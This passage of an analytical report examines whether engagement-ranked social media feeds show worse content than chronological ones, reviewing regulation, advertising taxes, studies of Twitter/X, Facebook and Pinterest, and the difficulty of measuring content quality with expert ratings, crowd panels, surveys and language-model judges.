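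Others would make engagement less profitable by taxing digital advertising. Maryland enacted the first American tax of this kind in 2021, at rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's worldwide revenue. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a much higher one, 50% of digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They hope it would push companies towards other sources of income, such as subscriptions.

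A tax on advertising revenue does not automatically change a platform's ranking. Suppose that feed A earns $100 per user from advertising and a better feed, B, earns $90. After a 50% tax, A earns $50 and B $45, so the company still chooses A. But if people like B enough to also spend $8 each on untaxed subscriptions, B earns $98 without the tax and $53 with it, so the tax makes B more profitable than A.

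| Revenue per user | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tax | $100 | $98 |
| With a 50% tax on advertising | $50 | $53 |

The tax now reverses the choice, but it works only if better posts bring in money that engagement does not. People who pay for a feed may want something different from accuracy or civility, and a company could sell subscriptions that remove the advertisements without changing the ranking.

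### From compulsive use to quality

Most of these laws and lawsuits aim at harm or compulsive use, which overlap with quality only in places. A few examples show where each would press a platform to rank differently:

| Example | Digital Services Act | Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | American design lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager's fortieth dieting video of the evening | Yes, as a risk to mental health | Only if she turns off autoplay or scrolling | Possibly, if her lawyers can blame the design |
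| A viral lie about where to vote | Yes, as a risk to elections | No | Probably not, because of Section 230 |
| A clickbait headline about a film star | Hardly ever | No | No |
| The lead test video, buried because its source is unknown | Only as part of a pattern that harms free expression | No | No |

The Digital Services Act has the broadest scope, since it covers risks to elections and public debate, but a feed could be shallow, repetitive and full of clickbait without creating a systemic risk. A platform could also obey every time limit in Meta's settlement and still show only low-quality content during the permitted two hours.

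The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, restricts how the largest platforms may rank, for instance by forbidding them to favour their own products. But *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) concludes that the Act protects certain choices and access rights without regulating the power to recommend as such. The paper lists 15 objectives that can pull a platform's recommendations away from independent advice, including engagement and retention.

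There are good reasons to limit liability to harm. A court can hear evidence that a girl became ill, but it would be acting as an editor if it ruled on whether her feed was any good. The trade-off is that the law then does little to define quality, especially in the United States, where plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by saying as little as possible about the posts. Their victories therefore give little guidance on which posts a platform should favour.

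The Commission has come closest to setting a standard for quality by asking TikTok to follow what users say they want. In September it also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could leave that rule with almost no effect, since large platforms already include other terms in their ranking scores. A company might comply by adding a term based on user surveys, with too little weight to change the order of any two posts. To prevent that, the law or the regulator would have to specify what platforms must ask users and how much the answers must count.

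## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people worse content?

Laws that push platforms away from engagement signals are based on the belief that ranking by engagement makes feeds worse. Researchers have tested this by comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones, either for the same people or for randomly assigned groups. The ranked feed was less civil on both Twitter and Facebook. Evidence on the trustworthiness of sources is mixed, and on Facebook it favoured the ranked feed.

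### Angrier tweets

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed together.

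The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, measured in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological tweets.

| Measure | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
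| Wish to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users were already seeing a lot of hostility from accounts they followed, and the ranking added to it. Participants may have misjudged the tone of some tweets, but GPT-4, a language model, labelled the same tweets with similar results.

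The study only partly supports the claim that ranking works against users' own judgement. People liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall and objected only to the political ones. The ranked feed made readers feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave readers happier but less angry, because companies test their rankings for retention.

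The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. Hostility fell, almost entirely because this removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Many tweets tied because people could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without giving people more tweets from their own side.

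Re-ranking 20 tweets is a weak test of what a platform could do by ranking thousands, especially since Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked about half of the 20. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### Posts that provoke replies

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why a ranking might favour posts that people don't want. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, from a standard psychological scheme. They then used a language model trained on human ratings to score the values expressed in posts from the accounts these people followed, and worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed.

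They compared each user's ranking of the values with the order in which the feed favoured them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were the same, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

| Compared with users' own values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 |
| Values the ranking favoured, all users | −0.15 |
| Values the ranking favoured, Democrats | −0.23 |
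| Values the ranking favoured, Republicans | −0.04 |

To some extent, people followed accounts that shared their values, but the ranking then favoured posts expressing other values. It tended to promote posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and to demote posts about caring. In a second study, the correlation between people's values and those the ranking favoured was again about −0.2 for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported only for Democrats.

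Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X gave a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with posts she dislikes may therefore get more of them.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those actions were replies, there were only about 65 replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs an experimental test. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* overstates the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That may be true of some replies, but not of likes and reposts.

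Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave better support for the explanation. He responded that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that the company knew angry replies brought people more of it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports him saying that in July X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data for the size of the drop, but he had little reason to invent the original problem.

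A post can be good even if it doesn't match a user's values. A user who cares most about protecting nature might learn something from a well-sourced article on crime. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed showing people only content aligned with their values would be "a very scary and dark reality". His study is useful evidence that X's ranking departed from what users say they care about, but it does not measure the accuracy or civility of posts.

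### Less news, from less extreme sources

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) judged X's ranked feed more favourably in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*. They followed 243 American users for three weeks in late 2023. After a week of normal use, a browser extension restricted each person's home page to one feed for a week and then to the other, in random order. The extension recorded every post that appeared on screen, about 846,000.

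Links to news sites appeared in 0.94% of posts during the ranked week and 3.26% during the chronological week. Wang and colleagues judged the sites using ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which scores news outlets for political slant and reliability. The outlets in the ranked feed were less extreme and less likely to share the user's politics. In the paper's summary, Wang and colleagues also call them slightly more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant. The "higher quality" in the title therefore refers to moderation and balance, not accuracy.

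Wang's study does not contradict Milli's, because Wang's quality measures depend on news links, which appeared in fewer than one post in 50. An insult without a link would count as hostile in Milli's study but would not affect Wang's measures. Whether the ranked feed informed people better is also debatable, because users saw about nine news links per 1,000 posts on the ranked feed and 33 on the chronological one. If the outlets on both feeds were equally reliable, the ranked feed contained less than a third as much reliable news.

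Users were about equally satisfied with X in the week with the ranked feed (3.21 out of 5) and the week with the chronological feed (3.23). They were more satisfied in the first week (3.38), when they could use either feed. Their impressions were a poor guide to reliability, since people who saw more reliable news rated the news on X as slightly less credible.

Two other studies show what replaced the news. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts in both of their participants' feeds in 2023:

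| Type of account | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Alexandros Efstratiou and colleagues reanalyzed Milli's data by individual account, matching 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. The ten accounts that reached the most people in the chronological feed included the *New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN, the BBC and Fox News. None of these were in the ranked feed's top ten, which instead included commentators such as Jack Posobiec and entertainment accounts such as Barstool Sports. Elon Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one.

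Replacing the Associated Press with a partisan commentator seems to make a feed's sources less reliable, but Wang's comparison would miss this because it rated only linked news sites. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) also cites audits that found Twitter's ranking boosted low-credibility content. However, chronological feeds favour accounts that post often, as many news organisations do, which may explain part of the difference between the feeds.

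### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 American election, outside academics worked with Meta on a series of experiments. In one, they moved a random selection of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December. Andrew Guess of Princeton University was the lead author of the resulting paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023).

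According to Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Facebook's chronological feed cut the share of uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. The ranked feed was therefore less civil but drew on better sources, probably in part because it rewarded comments, which people often leave in anger, and penalized false posts, which the chronological feed did not.

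The researchers measured trust crudely, counting every post by a user with two or more reports as untrustworthy, even a birthday photo. The finding is about source reliability, and it does not show how many of the posts were false.

Although the content changed, the researchers detected no change in affective polarisation, disagreement over issues, knowledge of the election or turnout. Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results:

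- **No reshares.** Removing reshared posts from people's feeds cut the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%. It had no detectable effect on polarisation.
- **Fewer like-minded sources.** Showing people about a third less content from sources that shared their politics also reduced uncivil content and misinformation. It had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes.

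These results count against the claim that ranking is the main cause of polarisation, but not against the claim that it makes feeds less civil, because a person can read insults for three months without changing her opinion of either party. The project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, suggested in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* that a few months might also be too short to undo the influence of platforms that had existed for many years.

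Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but he also concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### The emergency changes

The Meta study used an altered version of Facebook's usual ranked feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking during the experiment. Meta designed them to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election, and the published study did not report them.

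Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta on views of news links and found that the untrustworthy share fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. In the experiment, the amount of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes could therefore account for a considerable part of that gap.

Meta's emergency changes probably don't account for all of the difference between the feeds. If 10% of the content in the chronological feed was untrustworthy, the share in the ranked feed would be 5.9%. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24%, it would have been 7.8% under the usual ranking, still about a fifth less than in the chronological feed. This calculation applies the reduction to the whole experiment, although the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured covers only a little more than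 half of it. However, the two studies define "untrustworthy" differently, and a wave of false election claims may have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes.

Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta, by contrast, said it had been forthcoming.

The dispute weakens one defence of Facebook's ordinary ranking, but it shows how much control a platform has. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that changes to ranking can reduce misinformation, and they cite employees who say Meta reversed its changes to promote growth.

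### Switching ranking on and off

Almost everyone in the Meta experiment had used a ranked feed for years, so the study could test only what happens when a platform turns ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues tested turning ranking on as well as off, on X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between users who had to switch feeds and those who stayed on the one they already used.

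| Outcome | Switched ranking on | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching ranking off produced no statistically significant changes. The group that had it switched off was about three times as large as the other group, so an effect of similar size would probably have been detected.

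Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to accounts that people started following while their feeds were ranked and kept following afterward. After seven weeks of ranking, users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. The same thing may have happened on Facebook, which would help explain why the Meta study found no change in attitudes.

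Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but these users may also have differed in ways the survey did not record, such as wanting more control.

A shift to the right does not show that the posts were worse, and neither would a shift to the left. The study classified posts by political leaning and type of account, so it cannot show whether good arguments or false claims changed people's minds. It shows that a ranking can influence the opinions of people who never asked for political advice, which matters to anyone who judges the quality of content by its effect on society.

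The conservative tilt may not have come from a rule about politics. In Milli's data, right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed, but Efstratiou and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared after they adjusted for agitating language, attention from Musk and verification. The adjustment cannot prove the cause because this was not an experiment. Musk's attention also cannot fully explain the tilt, because before he bought the company, Twitter kept about two million randomly chosen users on a chronological feed and found that its ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources.

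### A simulated chronological feed

Experiments on individuals cannot show what would happen to public debate if everyone's feed changed. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) studied that question with a simulation based on Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022.

Their model first estimates how many posts each user sees from each politician or news outlet, given how often the account posts and what similar users retweeted the month before. It then estimates how likely the user is to retweet those posts, based on the user's own past retweets. To imitate a chronological feed, the researchers removed the influence of similar users and let users see only accounts they had retweeted the previous month.

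If everyone switched, the average user would retweet about 1.5 fewer posts a month but spread their retweets across more accounts. The audiences of different politicians and outlets would also overlap more. This happened in every simulation where everyone switched, and in 86% of simulations where only a tenth of users did.

Studies of real feeds suggest the opposite. Wang's participants saw news from more like-minded outlets in the chronological feed. In Milli's study, tweets from the other political side made up 11% of political tweets in the chronological feed and 16% in the ranked one. The simulation may miss this benefit of ranking because simulated users retweet only accounts they retweeted the month before, so it cannot show ranking introducing people to sources they go on to share.

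The studies of real feeds are better evidence than the simulation on the narrower question of what people see. But the simulation does give a reason to test a change across a whole community, because the change may affect public debate differently from how it affects any one user.

### Why the answers differ

The results conflict less when they are grouped by what the researchers meant by quality:

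| Meaning of quality | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Civility | Worse on Twitter in 2023 and on Facebook in 2020 |
| Source reliability | Better on Facebook in 2020; no clear difference among news links on X in 2023 |
| Users' own judgement | Slightly better on Twitter overall, but worse for political tweets |
| Range of political views | Wider on Twitter and X in 2023 |

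The critics' case is strongest on civility, because studies found the same result on two platforms with different owners and ranking systems. These studies offer only indirect evidence on accuracy, because they rate accounts or news outlets without checking individual claims.

The results also depend on the platform and year studied. In 2020, Facebook penalized false posts and was adding emergency measures. In early 2023, Twitter had a new owner whose posts were unusually prominent. X has since changed how it treats replies and released a rewritten ranking system, so even the 2024 findings may not describe its current feed.

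A more basic problem is that the chronological feed used as the baseline differs from a ranked feed in at least three ways. It usually leaves out strangers' posts, rewards frequent posting, and lacks the ranked feed's penalties for bad content. Any of these could explain a difference in content between the two feeds, even if ranking by engagement had little effect.

For example, suppose that 10% of posts in a chronological feed are misleading. Ranking by predicted engagement alone raises this to 14%, and the platform's penalties then halve it to 7%. A comparison of the two feeds would show fewer misleading posts in the ranked feed, even though ranking by engagement had increased their share. If the platform later dropped the penalties, 14% of the posts users see would be misleading, which is worse than the chronological feed, and the earlier comparison would not have revealed this risk.

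The baseline can also hide harm, because ranking has already influenced whom people follow and what creators post. Comparing the feeds on a single day would then understate ranking's effect over several years.

### A study that could settle it

A better experiment would change only the use of engagement. A platform could take all the posts available to a user at one moment, before its software has narrowed them down by predicted engagement, and build four feeds from them:

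- the platform's normal ranking
- a ranking by predicted engagement alone
- the normal ranking without its engagement terms
- a random selection

The platform could save these feeds without showing anyone the worst of them, then give a sample of posts from each to people who don't know which feed a post came from. Fact-checkers would judge accuracy, and a politically mixed panel would judge civility. Users would rate a smaller sample a day later. The sample should include a few posts from each of several thousand users.

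The critics would be right about engagement itself if the engagement-only feed showed people worse content than the random selection. If the normal ranking showed them better content than the random selection, the other terms in the company's ranking formula would be offsetting that harm. Both could be true, and then a regulator would have good reason to protect the penalties instead of demanding a chronological feed.

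The saved feeds could not show how creators would respond. To learn that, the platform would have to change the ranking for whole language communities or countries, chosen at random, for at least a year. The experiment should include new users, because no ranking has yet influenced which accounts they choose. The platform would also have to record every other change to its ranking and tell the researchers about them, so that nobody has to reconstruct those changes years later, as Bagchi and colleagues did. Only a platform can run such an experiment, and none has an obvious commercial reason to publish the results, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

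## Can quality be measured well enough to hold a platform to it?

Even a regulator who could order that experiment would need a way to score the posts, and a platform facing a fine would dispute the scores. A usable measure has to track the kind of quality it is meant to measure, be acceptable to people on different political sides, be cheap enough to use on thousands of posts, and keep working once platforms and creators can gain from a good score. Politically balanced panels of ordinary people come closest to meeting all four requirements, but only when the quality being measured is accuracy.

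### Expert ratings of news sources

Nobody can check every article, so professional raters score whole websites. NewsGuard gives each site up to 100 points on nine criteria, such as whether it publishes false content, corrects its errors and keeps news separate from opinion. A site with fewer than 60 points counts as unreliable, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*.

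*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 sites. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the raters mostly agreed on which sites were better, even though they used different criteria. They agreed less on how good each site was. The table shows some of their scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

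| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Panel of fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 100 | 83 | 81 | 100 |
| Chicago Tribune | 92 | 83 | 90 | 58 |
| Fox News | 57 | 58 | 61 | 48 |
| Breitbart | 50 | 50 | 51 | 18 |
| Before It's News | 0 | 42 | 1 | 0 |

If the pass mark is 60, Fox News fails on NewsGuard's rating but passes on Ad Fontes's. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) instead uses two cutoffs on Lin and colleagues' combined score, treating sites below 33 as unreliable and those above 66 as reliable. Fox News, at 53, and MSNBC, at 59, would both fall into the "questionable" group between them.

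Ratings also miss much of what people see. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found combined scores for only 40.9% of the British and American sources in its search results, and for hardly any Brazilian ones. The rated sources were the popular ones and supplied 71.6% of the British and American results. Social media is harder to cover because most posts don't link to a news site. The anonymous account that posted the lead test video, for example, would have no rating.

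A site's score is also a poor measure of any single article's quality. Lin and colleagues note that low-rated sites often reproduce accurate reports from agencies such as the Associated Press.

The ratings do worst on political acceptance. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.35 between how conservative a site's audience is and how highly experts rate it. Biased raters or a real difference in the sites' standards could produce that correlation, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

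Rating news outlets has led to a lawsuit in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative media. NewsGuard sued, calling the demand retaliation for its journalism. Its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, told MediaPost that the FTC was responding to lobbying by Newsmax, a conservative outlet that NewsGuard rates well below Fox News. Other raters also put Newsmax below Fox News, which suggests that NewsGuard's low score for Newsmax reflects more than the outlet's politics.

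The FTC dropped its demand in April 2026, after three large advertising agencies agreed, according to The Washington Times (2026), not to collude in using rating firms to decide where to buy advertising. In October, appeals judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. Whoever wins, a law that relied on a private company's ratings would give every government a reason to pressure that company.

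### Panels of ordinary people

Rating individual articles avoids judging a post by its publisher. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could rate articles this way. Facebook supplied articles that its software had selected, mostly because they were popular, possibly misleading, or about politics or health. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 of them, and 1,128 Americans each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The researchers averaged the Americans' ratings in groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

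The fact-checkers' own ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, and all three chose the same verdict for just under half of the articles. A balanced crowd of 22 people who could see the publisher's name reached a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match the professionals. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because averaging three fact-checkers' ratings cancels out some of their errors. A fourth fact-checker as good as the others should have a correlation of about 0.72 with that average. Still, the crowd came close, even though its members spent about 36 seconds on each article and did no research.

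In pairs of one true article and one that was not, a crowd of 26 rated the true article higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 74% and 78% for the rest.

Professional fact-checkers also agree more on clear questions. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how the *Washington Post* and the fact-checking site PolitiFact judged statements by Donald Trump. The two agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false but only moderately on how deceptive it was. A standard that asks only whether a claim is false would therefore be easier to enforce than one that grades degrees of deception. Agreement would probably be lower for a random sample of posts, because it would include more borderline claims.

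Balancing a crowd politically sacrifices little accuracy. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on non-political articles, but a crowd of Democrats alone did not do significantly better than a balanced one. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans considered fact-checkers biased, so a balanced crowd might be easier to defend than a panel of experts. They also warn that where one group far outnumbers another, a crowd could approve falsehoods about the minority.

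Ten raters cost about $0.90 per article at 2020 rates. Rating a million posts a day would cost more than $300 million a year, but an auditor needs only a sample. By the earlier calculation, an auditor would need about 3,800 independent posts from each feed to tell one with 2% false posts from one with 3%.

The raters' mistakes raise that number. Suppose that a panel catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

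- With 2% false posts, it flags (0.80 × 2%) + (0.05 × 98%) = 6.5%.
- With 3% false posts, it flags (0.80 × 3%) + (0.05 × 97%) = 7.25%.

The gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.75, and detecting it now takes about 17,800 posts from each feed. At $0.90 a post, the two feeds together would cost about $32,000, which a regulator could easily afford.

Panels are also fairly hard to manipulate if the organiser picks the raters and the posts at random. Supporters of a party cannot choose to rate a post they want to protect, as they can with Community Notes. But panels can judge accuracy only when a post makes a factual claim. Allen and colleagues had to discard 299 of the 796 articles Facebook sent them because the headline and opening lines made no such claim.

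### What people tell a survey

Measuring users' later judgement requires asking them, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose that half of a platform's users are glad they saw a post, and that glad users answer surveys 10% of the time and the others 5%. Then 67% of the respondents will be glad. A correction like Meta's doesn't help if the two groups are alike in every way the company records. The survey also misses people who disliked the feed enough to leave.

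The wording of the question also matters, as Meta showed when it chose between asking about a return visit and asking whether a video was worth the user's time. People may also give answers that make them look good, such as claiming to want documentaries when they would rather watch celebrity gossip.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to get around that last problem. They recruited young Americans who used social media for news and gave them one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. Low-quality posts came from conspiracy pages, highly partisan pages and sources with a NewsGuard score below 60.

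Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more. The researchers then interviewed 20 people, aged 19 to 24, and asked each to build a feed for an imaginary user: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They had participants choose for somebody else to reduce the pressure to look good. Participants picked from 15 posts and compared the result with a feed that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook.

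The feeds participants built resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their top posts came from more trustworthy sources, and the mix of left and right was about as broad. One participant deliberately put Fox News and CNN side by side. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying.

The study is good evidence that young people can describe a better news feed and build one, but weak evidence of how many have a gap between what they want and what they do. Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who showed no gap. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet, since a person only had to engage with a type of low-quality post and then give that type one coin or none. Participants divided ten coins among eight posts, so someone with no preference would have given most posts one coin.

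Four of the 20 people built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which American news sources were reliable. So a survey can show that people want accurate news, but those people may not be able to tell whether they got it.

### Return visits

Companies can avoid these problems by watching what people do over weeks or months. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* how Pinterest, where people collect pictures and ideas, looks for early signs that a user will come back. They studied users who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days a week over the next two weeks.

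Users who clicked on an unusually large share of the posts they saw were less likely to become regulars. Clicks had seemed to be a good sign until the researchers accounted for how many posts each person had seen. Saving posts and exploring related ones in depth remained good signs after that adjustment. The model's predictions were modestly accurate. Given one user who became a regular and one who did not, it identified the regular 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

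Pinterest then added such signals to its ranking. Most of the gains in tests lasting about a month were below 0.5%. One change, which penalised posts that people opened and left within a second, improved results for the home feed overall, but occasional users later became less active. Pinterest fixed this by lowering the limit to half a second for those users. A regulator who saw only the first average would have approved a change that made some users less active.

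Return visits are easy to record for every user, including those who ignore surveys, and no political side has a particular reason to object to them. But they measure whether people come back, not whether the posts were good. Pinterest's engineers call a chain of related posts a "rabbit hole" and treat a long one as a success. That makes sense when someone is planning a kitchen, but on TikTok the same measure would reward the chains of sad videos that the European Commission wants to break up.

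### Language models as judges

Unlike a human panel, a language model can read every post. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts on more than 6,000 claims, using its six labels from "true" to "pants on fire". With no outside information, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 would mean getting every label right. Web search improved scores moderately. Given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best model scored 0.90.

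Neither result is much evidence of what a platform could do today, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and current ones are far more capable. Each summary also included PolitiFact's verdict, so the score of 0.90 shows only that a model can match a claim to an existing fact-check. That is useful when an old falsehood resurfaces but doesn't help with a new one. More recent evidence from X is encouraging, since raters there have approved AI-written notes about twice as often as human ones.

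Political bias is harder to fix. In DeVerna and colleagues' tests, the sources that models cited from the web leaned strongly liberal. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that models tended to call right-leaning outlets unreliable when NewsGuard did not, and to call centrist and left-leaning ones reliable. A platform that used such a model would have trouble defending its scores to conservatives, even those who accepted NewsGuard.

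Some classifiers also inherit the faults of source ratings. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) labelled each article with its website's score because rating tens of thousands by hand was too laborious. A model trained on such labels could learn to recognise a publisher's style and mark down an accurate agency report on a low-rated site. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that read images have built-in associations between news brands and credibility, and warns that people could exploit them. Adding a trusted outlet's logo to a hoax might be enough to mislead such a model.

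One remedy is to let human judgements outweigh the model's verdict as they accumulate. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) combines the verdict with ratings from Community Notes by counting it as a fixed number of human ratings. Suppose it counts as ten and the model classifies a post as misleading. If four of the first five people rate the post credible, its credibility is 4/15, or 27%. If 80 of the first 100 do, it is 80/110, or 73%. But this formula counts all raters equally, so it drops the requirement for agreement across divides that makes Community Notes hard for one side to control.

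The cost of measuring quality limits researchers more than platforms. Bayiz and colleagues could not run their system on all 714,022 posts in their data, so they sampled 2,400 a year. Instagram, by contrast, already uses a language model to rate how informative its suggested posts are.

### When creators learn the score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from scoring well on it. Creators can often produce the signs of quality with much less effort than quality itself.

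Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 health videos, 200 by careful creators and 800 by careless ones. At first, 90% of the careful videos and 10% of the careless ones name a source on screen. That makes 260 videos with a source, of which 180, or 69%, are careful. The platform then decides to boost any video that names a source. Careless creators soon start pasting in the titles of medical papers they haven't read, and 80% of their videos now name a source. Of the 820 videos that now do, only 22% are careful, barely more than the 20% overall. No video has become more accurate, but the platform can report that the share of videos with a source has risen from 26% to 82%.

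The same thing could happen to NewsGuard's criteria. A site can add a corrections page and an "opinion" label in an afternoon, or mix its made-up stories with news agency reports. A language model that scores tone or structure is also easy to fool, because a creator can use another model to rewrite a post until it sounds informative.

A measure is safer when the easiest way to score well is to do careful work. A fact-checker who opens the medical paper would catch the careless creators. Platforms can also rank posts by one measure while the auditor uses a different one to rate a random sample of posts after people have seen them. Creators would then gain nothing directly from impressing the auditor, although the platform still would.

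### One feed, two verdicts

The choice of measure can decide whether a platform has broken the law. Suppose one regulator requires 80% of the news posts in a feed to come from sources with a quality score of at least 60. Another requires that, a day later, users rate at least 60% of the posts as worth their time.

Feed A contains 100 news posts, with 75 from well-rated newspapers, 15 from Fox News and 10 from unreliable sites. Many of the newspaper posts repeat the same crime and celebrity stories, and users say only 45 of the 100 posts are worth their time. Feed B has 60 posts from well-rated outlets and 40 from small local sites with lower ratings or none. Users say 72 of the 100 are worth their time.

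| Measure | Required | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source reliability, by Ad Fontes's ratings | 80% | 90%: passes | 60%: fails |
| Source reliability, by NewsGuard's 2022 ratings | 80% | 75%: fails | 60%: fails |
| Users' later judgement | 60% | 45%: fails | 72%: passes |

Feed A's result on source reliability depends entirely on Fox News, so a new rating for that outlet could change the result even if the feed stayed the same. NewsGuard's score for Fox News was 57 in Lin and colleagues' 2022 data, but Kim and colleagues later listed the outlet among sources scoring at least 60.

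### A floor, a trend or a published figure

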